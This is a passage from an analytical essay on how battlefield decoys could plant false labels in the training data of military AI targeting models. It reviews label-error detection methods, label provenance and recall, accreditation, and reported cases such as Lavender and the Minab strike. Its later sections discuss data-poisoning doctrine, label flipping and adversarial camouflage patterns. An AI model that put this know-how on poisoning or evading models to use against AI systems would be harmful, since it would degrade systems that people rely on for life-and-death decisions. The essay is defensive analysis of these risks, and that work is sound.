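Civilian test sets have a milder form of this problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Correcting them hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But when the models were scored only on the images whose labels had been corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The larger networks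 had apparently learned more of the labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

This reversal may be exaggerated. The suspect labels were identified using a network closely related to ResNet-18, and the comparison used only pictures where people agreed with that network's alternative label, which probably favoured similar networks. A calculation based on the reversal is still relevant to military test sets. Scored against correct labels, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if about 9 per cent of the test pictures had originally been mislabelled. That share is about 3 per cent in ImageNet and 15 per cent in the launcher example.

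### Labels that the model contradicts

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method of the same name for finding wrong labels. The developer trains a model on part of the dataset and applies it to the rest, then rotates the parts so that every image gets its probabilities from a model that never trained on it. Each class has a threshold, the average probability that the model assigns to that class for images with that label. An image labelled "truck" counts as a probable launcher if its launcher probability reaches the launcher threshold. The software uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and can then remove that many, starting with the labels that conflict most with the model's predictions. In ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile".

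The method assumes class-conditional noise, in which every decoy has the same chance of being labelled "launcher". Suppose instead that labellers saw 160 images of one dummy design and labelled 150 of them "launcher" and 10 "decoy". The dataset also contains 850 images of real launchers and 190 of decoys of other designs, all correctly labelled. For these images, the model gives the right class an average probability of 90 per cent.

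For the troublesome design, the model learns a launcher probability of about 94 per cent and a decoy probability of 6 per cent. The threshold for "decoy" is 86 per cent, so the software flags none of the 150 false labels. The threshold for "launcher" is 91 per cent, so it flags the ten correct labels as errors. Deleting them would remove the only examples that identify this design as a decoy. If labellers had got 150 of the 160 images right, the same software would have found the ten wrong labels.

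Confident learning also misses many honest mistakes. In the study of test sets, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of ImageNet pictures. The experts found a problem with 41 per cent of the labels that the software had flagged, and with 16 per cent of those it had not. Because the software had flagged only about a tenth of the pictures, most of the problems were in pictures it had not flagged, although more than half of these pictures with problems showed two classes at once. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty (2021)* likewise found that the errors confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised.

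Newer methods have not solved this. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found no consensus on which approach was best. In their own tests, the method that usually did best compared the model's score for the given label with its highest score for any other label. On the dummy above, that comparison strongly favours the false label. They also let each method flag as many labels as the dataset had errors. A developer facing an unknown decoy would have to guess that number.

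Object detection datasets can also have missing boxes, where an object was never labelled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, carefully relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and found that at least 18 per cent of the labels were missing or inaccurate. The best methods for detecting label errors missed up to 66 per cent of them. The pedestrians weren't deliberately concealed, so a search for unlabelled launchers under camouflage would probably miss a larger share.

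Developers can also train a model to spot bad labels. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them (2025)* spoils good labels to produce training examples, but acknowledges that simulated errors are unlikely to cover every real kind. A developer could relabel pictures of known dummies as "launcher" to create such examples. This might help the model find more copies of those dummies, but would help much less with a new design.

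### Small penalties

Other methods try to ignore wrong labels during training. They rely on the tendency of networks to learn clear, consistent patterns first and memorise exceptions later. Early in training, a wrong label therefore usually produces a larger penalty than a correct one.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the images with the smallest penalties for the other to train on. The two networks start from different random settings, so each can filter out some errors that the other would have kept. They use every image at first, but by the tenth pass through the data they drop a share equal to the estimated error rate. On handwritten digits, with 45 per cent of each digit's labels changed to one other digit, the method raised accuracy from 57 to 88 per cent.

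For the dummy above, this selection removes correct labels before the false one. The model gives the dummy a 94 per cent probability of being a launcher, so the false label "launcher" has a penalty of only about 0.06. The correct label "decoy" would have a penalty of 2.8 and be removed first. A real launcher in a murky picture, to which the model gives 60 per cent, has a penalty of 0.5, so its correct label would also be removed before the dummy's false one.

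DivideMix, which replaces suspect labels with the model's own, also relies on small penalties. It fits two bell curves to the penalties and treats images that fit the lower-penalty curve as correctly labelled. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) found that this fails when labellers consistently confuse particular classes, because the network quickly learns the confusion and nearly all penalties fall close to zero. They added a term that discourages confident predictions early in training, which spreads the penalties out again, but it can't separate a dummy from a launcher if the labels treat them alike.

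In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels that have a visible cause. They degraded pictures from CIFAR-10, for instance by adding grain, and had a group of classifiers label the degraded versions. They then trained new networks on the original pictures with those labels. This is similar to an analyst labelling a blurred image before a developer trains a model on a sharper image of the same object. The table compares the results with those from an existing benchmark, in which the classifiers mislabelled ordinary pictures because they were poorly trained.

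| Training method | Poor labellers, 48% wrong | Degraded pictures, 49% wrong | Degraded pictures, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63% accurate | 61% | 85% |
| Co-teaching | 66% | 45% | 87% |
| DivideMix | 58% | 46% | 72% |

At a similar error rate, the two methods for handling wrong labels did much worse than ordinary training when the errors came from degraded pictures. The errors were concentrated in the "frog" class because grain made many animals and vehicles look like frogs to the classifiers. Only 24 per cent of the pictures labelled "frog" showed one. Dummies mislabelled as launchers similarly concentrate errors in the launcher class. Co-teaching still helped slightly when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, so the finding applies mainly to heavy noise. DivideMix scored below ordinary training in every column, which suggests that this setup didn't suit it.

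### Labellers who agree

If several people label each image, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts from the majority answers and works out how often each labeller disagrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable labellers, and repeats the process until the answers stop changing.

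*Snorkel (2017)* spells out the assumptions. Labellers make their mistakes independently, and a labeller's accuracy depends at most on the class, never on the particular image. If n labellers each judge every image and their average accuracy a is above one half, the expected error rate is at most

e^(−2n(a − ½)²)

For eleven labellers who are each 90 per cent accurate, the limit is 3 per cent. That limit doesn't hold for dummies that fool most labellers, because a labeller's accuracy then depends on the image.

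The method can also penalise the only analyst who is right. Suppose nine analysts label all 1,000 objects in the test set as launchers, and a tenth analyst recognises 120 of the decoys among them. The software will estimate that the tenth analyst mistakes 12 per cent of launchers for decoys, and will give less weight to that analyst's next decoy label.

Several papers from 2026 deal with labellers who share mistakes, mostly because developers now use groups of language models to judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found that nine such models provided about as much information as two independent ones. A common formula for the number of effective votes is

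n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. A correlation of 0.4 is enough to reduce nine votes to about two. Analysts who trained together and look at the same photograph could easily have correlated errors as well, although nobody appears to have published a figure.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models (2026)* replaces the independence assumption with a model of how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, and lets that tendency vary with the true class. This should help if some analysts recognize a dummy and others repeat each other's mistake, but it can't help much when everyone gives the same answer.

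Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, address what to do after such agreement. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an object is a launcher, a 25 per cent chance that the label is an ordinary slip, and a 25 per cent chance that the object is a dummy good enough to fool everyone. Reviewers approve the launcher label 90 per cent of the time if the object is a real launcher or the dummy, and 30 per cent of the time if the label is a slip. Five approvals almost rule out a slip, but they raise the chance that the launcher is real only to 67 per cent, and more approvals would not raise it further. A developer who overlooks the dummy and starts with even odds between a launcher and a slip will calculate 99.6 per cent.

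Their software tracks both possibilities and chooses whether to accept the label, request another review, get a fresh label, send the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. They prove that a method that assumes reviews are independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label, and that a fresh label can sometimes settle a case that more reviews can't. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the combined cost of checks and errors fell by only about 5 per cent compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Users must also tell the software in advance how often shared bias occurs and how it affects reviewers, which nobody knows for a new decoy design.

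### Evidence from outside the picture

A radar pass, a later image or a visit to the wreck can show whether a label is false when re-examining the photograph can't. An army can't check every label this way, because sensors are busy and most of the objects have since moved, but a random sample can show roughly how common the errors are. If strong evidence shows that 15 of 100 randomly chosen launcher labels are false, the share in the whole dataset is probably between 9 and 23 per cent. A dummy design that makes up 3 per cent of the labels has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and one that makes up 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance.

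It is hard to make the sample random, though. The labels an army can confirm most easily belong to vehicles it captured or parked on its own test range, and nearly all of those are real. A check limited to them would make the dataset look much more accurate than it is.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it correctly flags a share d of the dummies and wrongly flags a share f of the real launchers, the true share of dummies is

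(share flagged − f) / (d − f)

If d is 90 per cent, f is 5 per cent and 15 per cent of a dataset's launcher labels are on dummies, 17.75 per cent of the launcher labels will be flagged, and the formula will give the correct figure of 15 per cent. The developer can then correct the model's measured precision without knowing which labels are wrong. Trials with known decoys, like the Danish test with radar satellites, could provide d and f. If the opponent's dummies are better than those in the trial, the estimate will be too low. With a true d of 45 per cent, for example, the same calculation would give 7 per cent instead of 15.

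Each source of evidence has its own gaps:

- Later imagery can show that an object hasn't moved for a month, but crews also leave real launchers parked, and a team can move a dummy.
- Radio or radar emissions can point to a working unit, but silence is weak evidence of a dummy because real crews also keep quiet, and some decoys imitate emissions.
- Wreckage is the best evidence of what something was, but usually somebody has to reach it before the owner clears it away.

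Blind relabelling, in which a new person labels the object without seeing the old label or the model's suggestion, is much cheaper. It removes automation bias and stops one analyst from copying another. But to detect deception, the new labeller needs different evidence, such as a radar image, and no hint of what the photograph showed.

Krohley (2025) argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* that the US military should feed its AI systems structured reports from firsthand observers. The article is mainly about societies and online disinformation, but the proposal would also suit vehicle labels. A soldier beside an abandoned launcher could fill in a short form, with photographs and coordinates, that could be used to correct the label on every archived image of that launcher.

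### How to recall a label

When somebody exposes a dummy, the developer has to find everything that came from it. That requires a provenance record for each label, which should give the image, the object's place and time, the analyst's report, the labeller, any model that suggested the label and the evidence for the label. The records should also let the developer look up which models were trained on a given label and which labels those models later produced.

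In the earlier self-training example, 50 false labels in a seed set led a model to add 1,800 more, along with 2,800 correct ones. With full provenance, the developer can withdraw all 4,600 machine-made labels within minutes of learning about the dummy, though this also removes the 2,800 correct ones until somebody has checked them. Without provenance, no record separates these labels from thousands of other launcher labels.

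Civilian experiments give a rough idea of how long checking would take. Experts reviewing ImageNet took 67 seconds each per picture, and at least two looked at each picture. At that rate, 4,600 labels would take two experts about 170 hours in total. In the KITTI experiment, getting eleven quick answers from paid workers took 38 seconds per box in total, or about 49 hours for 4,600. That was less than the 44 seconds it took to draw a new box, but Penquitt and colleagues warn that low-quality rechecking can introduce more errors than it removes. These estimates apply only if the picture contains the answer. For a good dummy, most of the effort will go into getting other evidence.

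Provenance records can't link dummies that different analysts mislabelled separately. Once someone has exposed a dummy's design, a developer can search the archive for similar images, but the search will also return real launchers. The intelligence that exposed the dummy may be too secret for a labelling contractor to see. The agency could then mark the label as withdrawn without giving the reason, but the contractor's staff would learn nothing from the mistake.

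Withdrawing a label does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to retrain the model, test it again and replace the copies in use, as well as any smaller models trained on its output. If the corrected model has to repeat an approval process, the delay could be a greater burden than the computing. Meanwhile, units may have to choose between a detector with a known fault and no detector.

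### Room for doubt

A "decoy" class lets labellers record dummies they recognise, but it helps only with designs that somebody has already identified as decoys.

Asking labellers separate questions might work better than giving them a single list. In the KITTI experiment, workers were more consistent when they judged whether something was a real human and what it was doing than when they were asked whether it was a pedestrian. A military labeller could record that an object has the shape of a launcher, then answer separately whether it is real, fake or unknown. A detector could learn the shape from all of these images, while a second model could learn to spot dummies from only the images where the object was confirmed as real or fake. This is a suggestion by analogy, since the KITTI workers were judging ordinary street scenes.

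Where the answer is uncertain, a label can hold a probability instead of a class. This is called a soft label. If q is the probability in the label and p is the model's prediction, the penalty becomes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. An analyst's "probable launcher" could enter training as 0.7 rather than as a definite launcher, and a commander would later see that doubt in the model's output.

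An accurate value for q is hard to find. Developers often use the share of labellers who chose a class, but if eleven people all mistake a dummy for a launcher, the soft label gives "launcher" a probability of 100 per cent. Checking a random sample against outside evidence gives a better estimate. If 15 per cent of the sampled launcher labels are false, the developer could set q to 0.85 for every unconfirmed launcher. This makes the model's average confidence more accurate, but it doesn't help the model distinguish real launchers from dummies.

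### Accreditation and data security

In 2024 NGA started a pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. According to NGA (2024), the scheme evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". MeriTalk (2025) reported that by May 2025 the agency had a standard model card, which summarizes a model's properties, and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. A year later the agency was inviting companies to put their models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

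AGAIM could help a great deal, because it examines how developers test their models as well as how the models score. An assessor could ask who labelled the test set, what evidence they had and whether the set contains confirmed dummies. But the standards Whitworth listed for reporters were accuracy, precision, errors in location and "distinction" (telling combatants from non-combatants), and developers measure all of these against labels. If the test set is the one with 150 hidden dummies, model A passes with a perfect score, and its users have more reason to trust it because it is accredited.

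The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025), its guidance on securing AI data, with two other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The guidance concentrates on three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives (ADMIN Magazine, *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*). Its recommendations include digital signatures and provenance tracking (CDO Magazine, *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems*, 2025).

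A digital signature proves only that a file hasn't been altered since it was signed, so it can't expose a dummy in an authentic photograph. Provenance tracking is far more useful against decoys, because recalling bad labels depends on it. Monitoring for drift might also help. If launcher detections double in a month and no other intelligence indicates new deliveries, someone should check what the model is detecting.

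### Can veterans recognise the fakes?

In 2024, Whitworth argued that people would have to keep training the models and warned of "very clever adversaries out there that will confound some of the training data", GovCIO Media reported. He trusted analysts with decades of experience to recognise this very quickly and make sure the model was recalibrated.

Some evidence supports his confidence. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners, and a slower review after the Gulf War found that many reported Scud launchers had been other vehicles. Veterans also don't have to catch every dummy, because recognising one is enough to start a recall if the records exist. In the self-training example, 1,850 of 5,100 launcher labels were false, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 36 dummies. If a veteran has a 10 per cent chance of recognising each one, the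 chance of recognising at least one is about 98 per cent.

That calculation holds only if veterans see a random sample and each dummy gives them a separate chance to catch the error. If they see only the model's low-confidence detections, the 36 dummies may never reach them. If all 36 come from one workshop and share no visible flaw, a veteran who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. NGA also wants to turn its analysts' reports into labels, so some of the false labels may be the veterans' own. They would then need new evidence to find their mistake, as Haun did with the burning barn in Kosovo.

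## Has a fielded military system been shown to learn from deceived labels?

There is no publicly known case in which a deceived analyst's report led to a false label that caused a fielded model to make mistakes, although decoys have fooled observers in several wars and NGA wants to turn more of its analysts' reports into labels. To prove such a case, someone would need the analyst's report on the decoy, the label that came from it and a model trained on that label. They would also have to show that the model's mistake goes away when developers correct the label and retrain, because a model can mistake a dummy for a launcher without having trained on a mislabelled one.

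### Why the silence proves little

As with counts of successful decoys, neither army has all the evidence, because the army that built the decoy can't see the labels and the army that made the labels believes they are correct. An army that later discovers its mistake has good reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell the opponent which decoys had worked and which ones analysts can now recognise. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues advise the Pentagon to prioritise protecting its training data. An army that follows this advice won't publish the records that would show its system had learned from deceived labels.

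If such an error has happened once, the army might have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the decoy and a 30 per cent chance of then tracing a model's mistakes to the label, and the story might then have a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. The probability that the public would hear of the case is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.9 per cent. Someone who had thought one case and no cases equally likely should, after hearing of none, lower the probability of a case from 50 to 49.8 per cent. If the choice were between 20 cases and none, the probability would fall only to 45 per cent. These figures are invented, but any set of small chances would give a similar result.

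Secrecy isn't complete, though. Since 2021, a general has publicly described a failed US Air Force test, and insiders have talked to journalists about alleged flaws in an Israeli targeting program and some of the causes of an American strike on an Iranian school. Many civilians had died in the Israeli and Iranian cases. Insiders have much less reason to talk about a detector that wastes missiles on plywood decoys.

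There has also been little time for a case to come to light. In September 2021 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, announced that the service had used AI for automated target recognition in "a live operational kill chain" for the first time that year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

### An Air Force program that was confidently wrong

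The failed test involved a different, experimental program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, included in a December news summary by Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021), quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the developers for training it on the wrong data.

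"Wrong" here meant unrepresentative. Every label in the training set may have been correct, and the missiles looked different from above. Developers can fix that by adding correctly labelled overhead images, but if analysts keep mislabelling a decoy, adding more images of it makes the model's mistake worse.

The test matters for pseudo-labelling because about three quarters of the labels would have been false if developers had used the program's detections as labels. A confidence threshold might have let many of those through. The test is good evidence that a military program can assign high confidence to wrong answers, but it did not involve decoys.

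### Lavender's loose category

+972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. The program learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

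One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The source thought this made Lavender more likely to select civilians by mistake. Another officer recalled that when the army defined "operative" more broadly, Lavender started to select civil defence workers and police officers. Fortune (2024) repeated the claim about the training data but took it from the same investigation, so the claim still rests on one person's account.

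The Israeli military rejects the allegations. It told +972 Magazine that its systems are only auxiliary tools and that an analyst must examine each target independently. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a statement that the military "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives".

If the source is right, Lavender is the closest known case of a fielded military system that went wrong because of its labels. But it rated people, mostly from data such as their communications, and nobody had deceived the team about who the civil defence workers were when it put them in the category. The legal scholar Emelie Andersin writes more generally, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, that categories that are too broad or ambiguous lead to systematic errors.

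The army reportedly tested Lavender by having intelligence staff check a random sample of several hundred of its choices by hand. They judged that 90 per cent had links to Hamas, and the army then approved the program's sweeping use. The meaning of that figure depends on what the checkers counted as a link. If they used the same loose category as the training team, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer, just as a test set does with a dummy mislabelled as real. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of any process for correcting the program while it was in use.

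### Old records and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials named AI as only one of four causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the same investigation, identifies the AI system as Maven.

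CNN reported in July that American personnel ignored warnings about old entries in a database, according to a Greek summary of the story (Σγούρδου, 2026, *CNN*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, also based on CNN's reporting, adds that the military delayed an intelligence review connected to the school strike. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, also treats the strike as an intelligence failure. Nothing in this reporting points to a decoy or to a model trained on false labels.

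An outdated record presumably matched the picture the analyst was labeling, so that picture and its label still form a sound training example. The label becomes false only if someone attaches it to a newer picture of the same place. When an analyst records a decoy as a launcher, however, the label is false from the start.

If CNN's account of Minab is right, someone had already warned that the entries were old, but the warning didn't change how others used them. An attempt to recall bad labels by warning people about a newly exposed decoy could fail in the same way.

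### Decoys against AI in a Chinese exercise

The clearest public example of decoys fooling AI-assisted targeting comes from an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One reports that one side's commander spread decoy guns across the range and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, Blue, fired on the decoys after its sensors and AI-assisted targeting selected them, which gave away Blue's own positions. The exercise's controllers then revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units.

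This deceived a system in use. It could have worked just as well on a model trained on perfect labels if the training set contained no decoys of that kind.

| Case | Deliberate deception | False labels in training | Fielded system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq 1991, Kosovo 1999 | Yes | No known model | No known model |
| Air Force test, disclosed 2021 | No | None reported | No, experimental |
| Lavender, reported 2024 | None reported | Alleged by one source | Yes, according to officers; the military denies it |
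| Zhurihe exercise, reported 2025 | Yes | None reported | Used in an exercise |
| Minab strike, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Yes |

### What is known about intent

Chinese military writers openly discuss corrupting an opponent's data. In May 2025 PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, described attacks on an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power. According to Defense One, "counter-data" operations include feeding in junk data, inserting corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radar and heat sensors. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists data pollution and hidden backdoors.

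The phrase "corrupted examples" suggests an interest in training data as well as in systems already in use. But doctrine is better evidence of an army's intentions than of its capabilities, and the article describes no operation in which Chinese forces corrupted a foreign model's training set.

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses how the United States could covertly make an opponent's AI less reliable, and warns that others could use the same techniques on American surveillance and targeting models. One of these techniques is label flipping, in which an attacker replaces correct labels with wrong ones. This normally requires access to the dataset, but a decoy that fools an analyst has much the same effect without it.

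Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis built on large amounts of data makes data corruption possible as a military strategy. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, goes further and calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The primer lists annotation among the possible entry points for an attack, and targeting and surveillance among the systems at risk. It also points out that an attacker may not have to break into anything if they can put corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up, a description that fits a dummy launcher in a field quite well.

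The primer's four main cases are all civilian, however:

- users who rapidly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay
- manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a collection of images from the web
- a Russian-linked network that places manipulated content where AI models may find it
- a research study on the blood thinner warfarin, in which small changes to the data misled a medical model

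They support the claim that poisoning works in general, but none involves a targeting system. Israel's cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research arm supported the project behind the primer, and both have an interest in the threat being taken seriously. Hershkovitz defines poisoning as intentional manipulation. An army that puts out a decoy only to draw a missile hasn't poisoned any training data by that definition, even if images of the decoy end up in a training set.

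Maurin, the former Pokrovsk fighter who founded a decoy company, wants armies to design deception to fool the enemy's automated classifiers as well as its commanders. His evidence from his own service is a fake radio call in January 2025, which brought Russian soldiers out of a bunker to check a trench while a Ukrainian drone watched. The call deceived people, and Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because someone who sells decoys would gain from claiming more.

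### Is it worth attempting?

For an army that already builds decoys, damage to the other side's labels is probably a bonus rather than something to plan around. The main argument for attempting it is that it adds no expense, because the decoys are already in the field to draw fire or waste analysts' time. If a decoy also spoils a training set, the benefit may last long after the decoy is destroyed.

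An army that deliberately tries to corrupt a model's training labels may have to give up some of its ability to fool analysts. It would want to keep using one decoy design so that false labels for it accumulate, but it would also want to change the design as soon as somebody exposes it, so that analysts are still fooled. A commander who has to protect real launchers next week will presumably change the design. Misleading the model also has limited benefit, because the model can still find real launchers.

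The deceiver also can't tell whether the deception has corrupted any labels or how to improve it, because a missile strike on a dummy shows that someone took it for a target, but not that anyone put its picture in a training set. The stronger reply to this objection is that a decoy builder only has to know what fools analysts, and enemy strikes provide some of that information. A weaker reply is that attackers can sometimes do a lot of damage with little knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that classified 73 per cent of small everyday pictures correctly. An attack by someone who knew the model perfectly cut that to 8 per cent, and an attack by someone with neither its training data nor its design cut it to 18 per cent. But these attacks changed the pixels of test pictures rather than the labels, and the researchers suspect that the pictures were unusually easy to imitate.

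Another objection is that decoys can help the defender. Zhang and colleagues note that the false alarms decoys cause could give the defender examples to train on immediately. In their radar experiment, they simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles, and a detector's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56.

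However, the researchers already knew which vehicle was under each reflector, so they retrained on correct labels. An army whose analysts still thought a dummy was real would retrain on false labels. An article from the US Army War College similarly assumes that operators can, at least in principle, verify a model's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. Retraining helps only after somebody has exposed the decoy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours, but that the time needed to notice an attack varies greatly and depends partly on luck and spot checks.

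They also judged attacks designed to hide objects from AI to be less practical than ordinary techniques. They filmed a Jeep from a drone, with and without printed patterns meant to confuse a detector. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the field, the patterns stopped working once the drone was above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer make them out. From realistic distances, an army might need patterns the size of football fields. Even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, since video at 30 frames per second gives

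1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

between failures.

These results are weak evidence against the effectiveness of decoys, which the researchers explicitly left for future work. A decoy is one of the ordinary techniques, and it doesn't share the pattern's weaknesses. A full-size dummy has a launcher's outline at any distance where a real launcher would. The 3.3-second figure also depends on the detector's errors being independent from frame to frame, whereas a good dummy looks like a launcher in every frame. The study's advice to combine photographs, radar and intercepted signals does apply to decoys.
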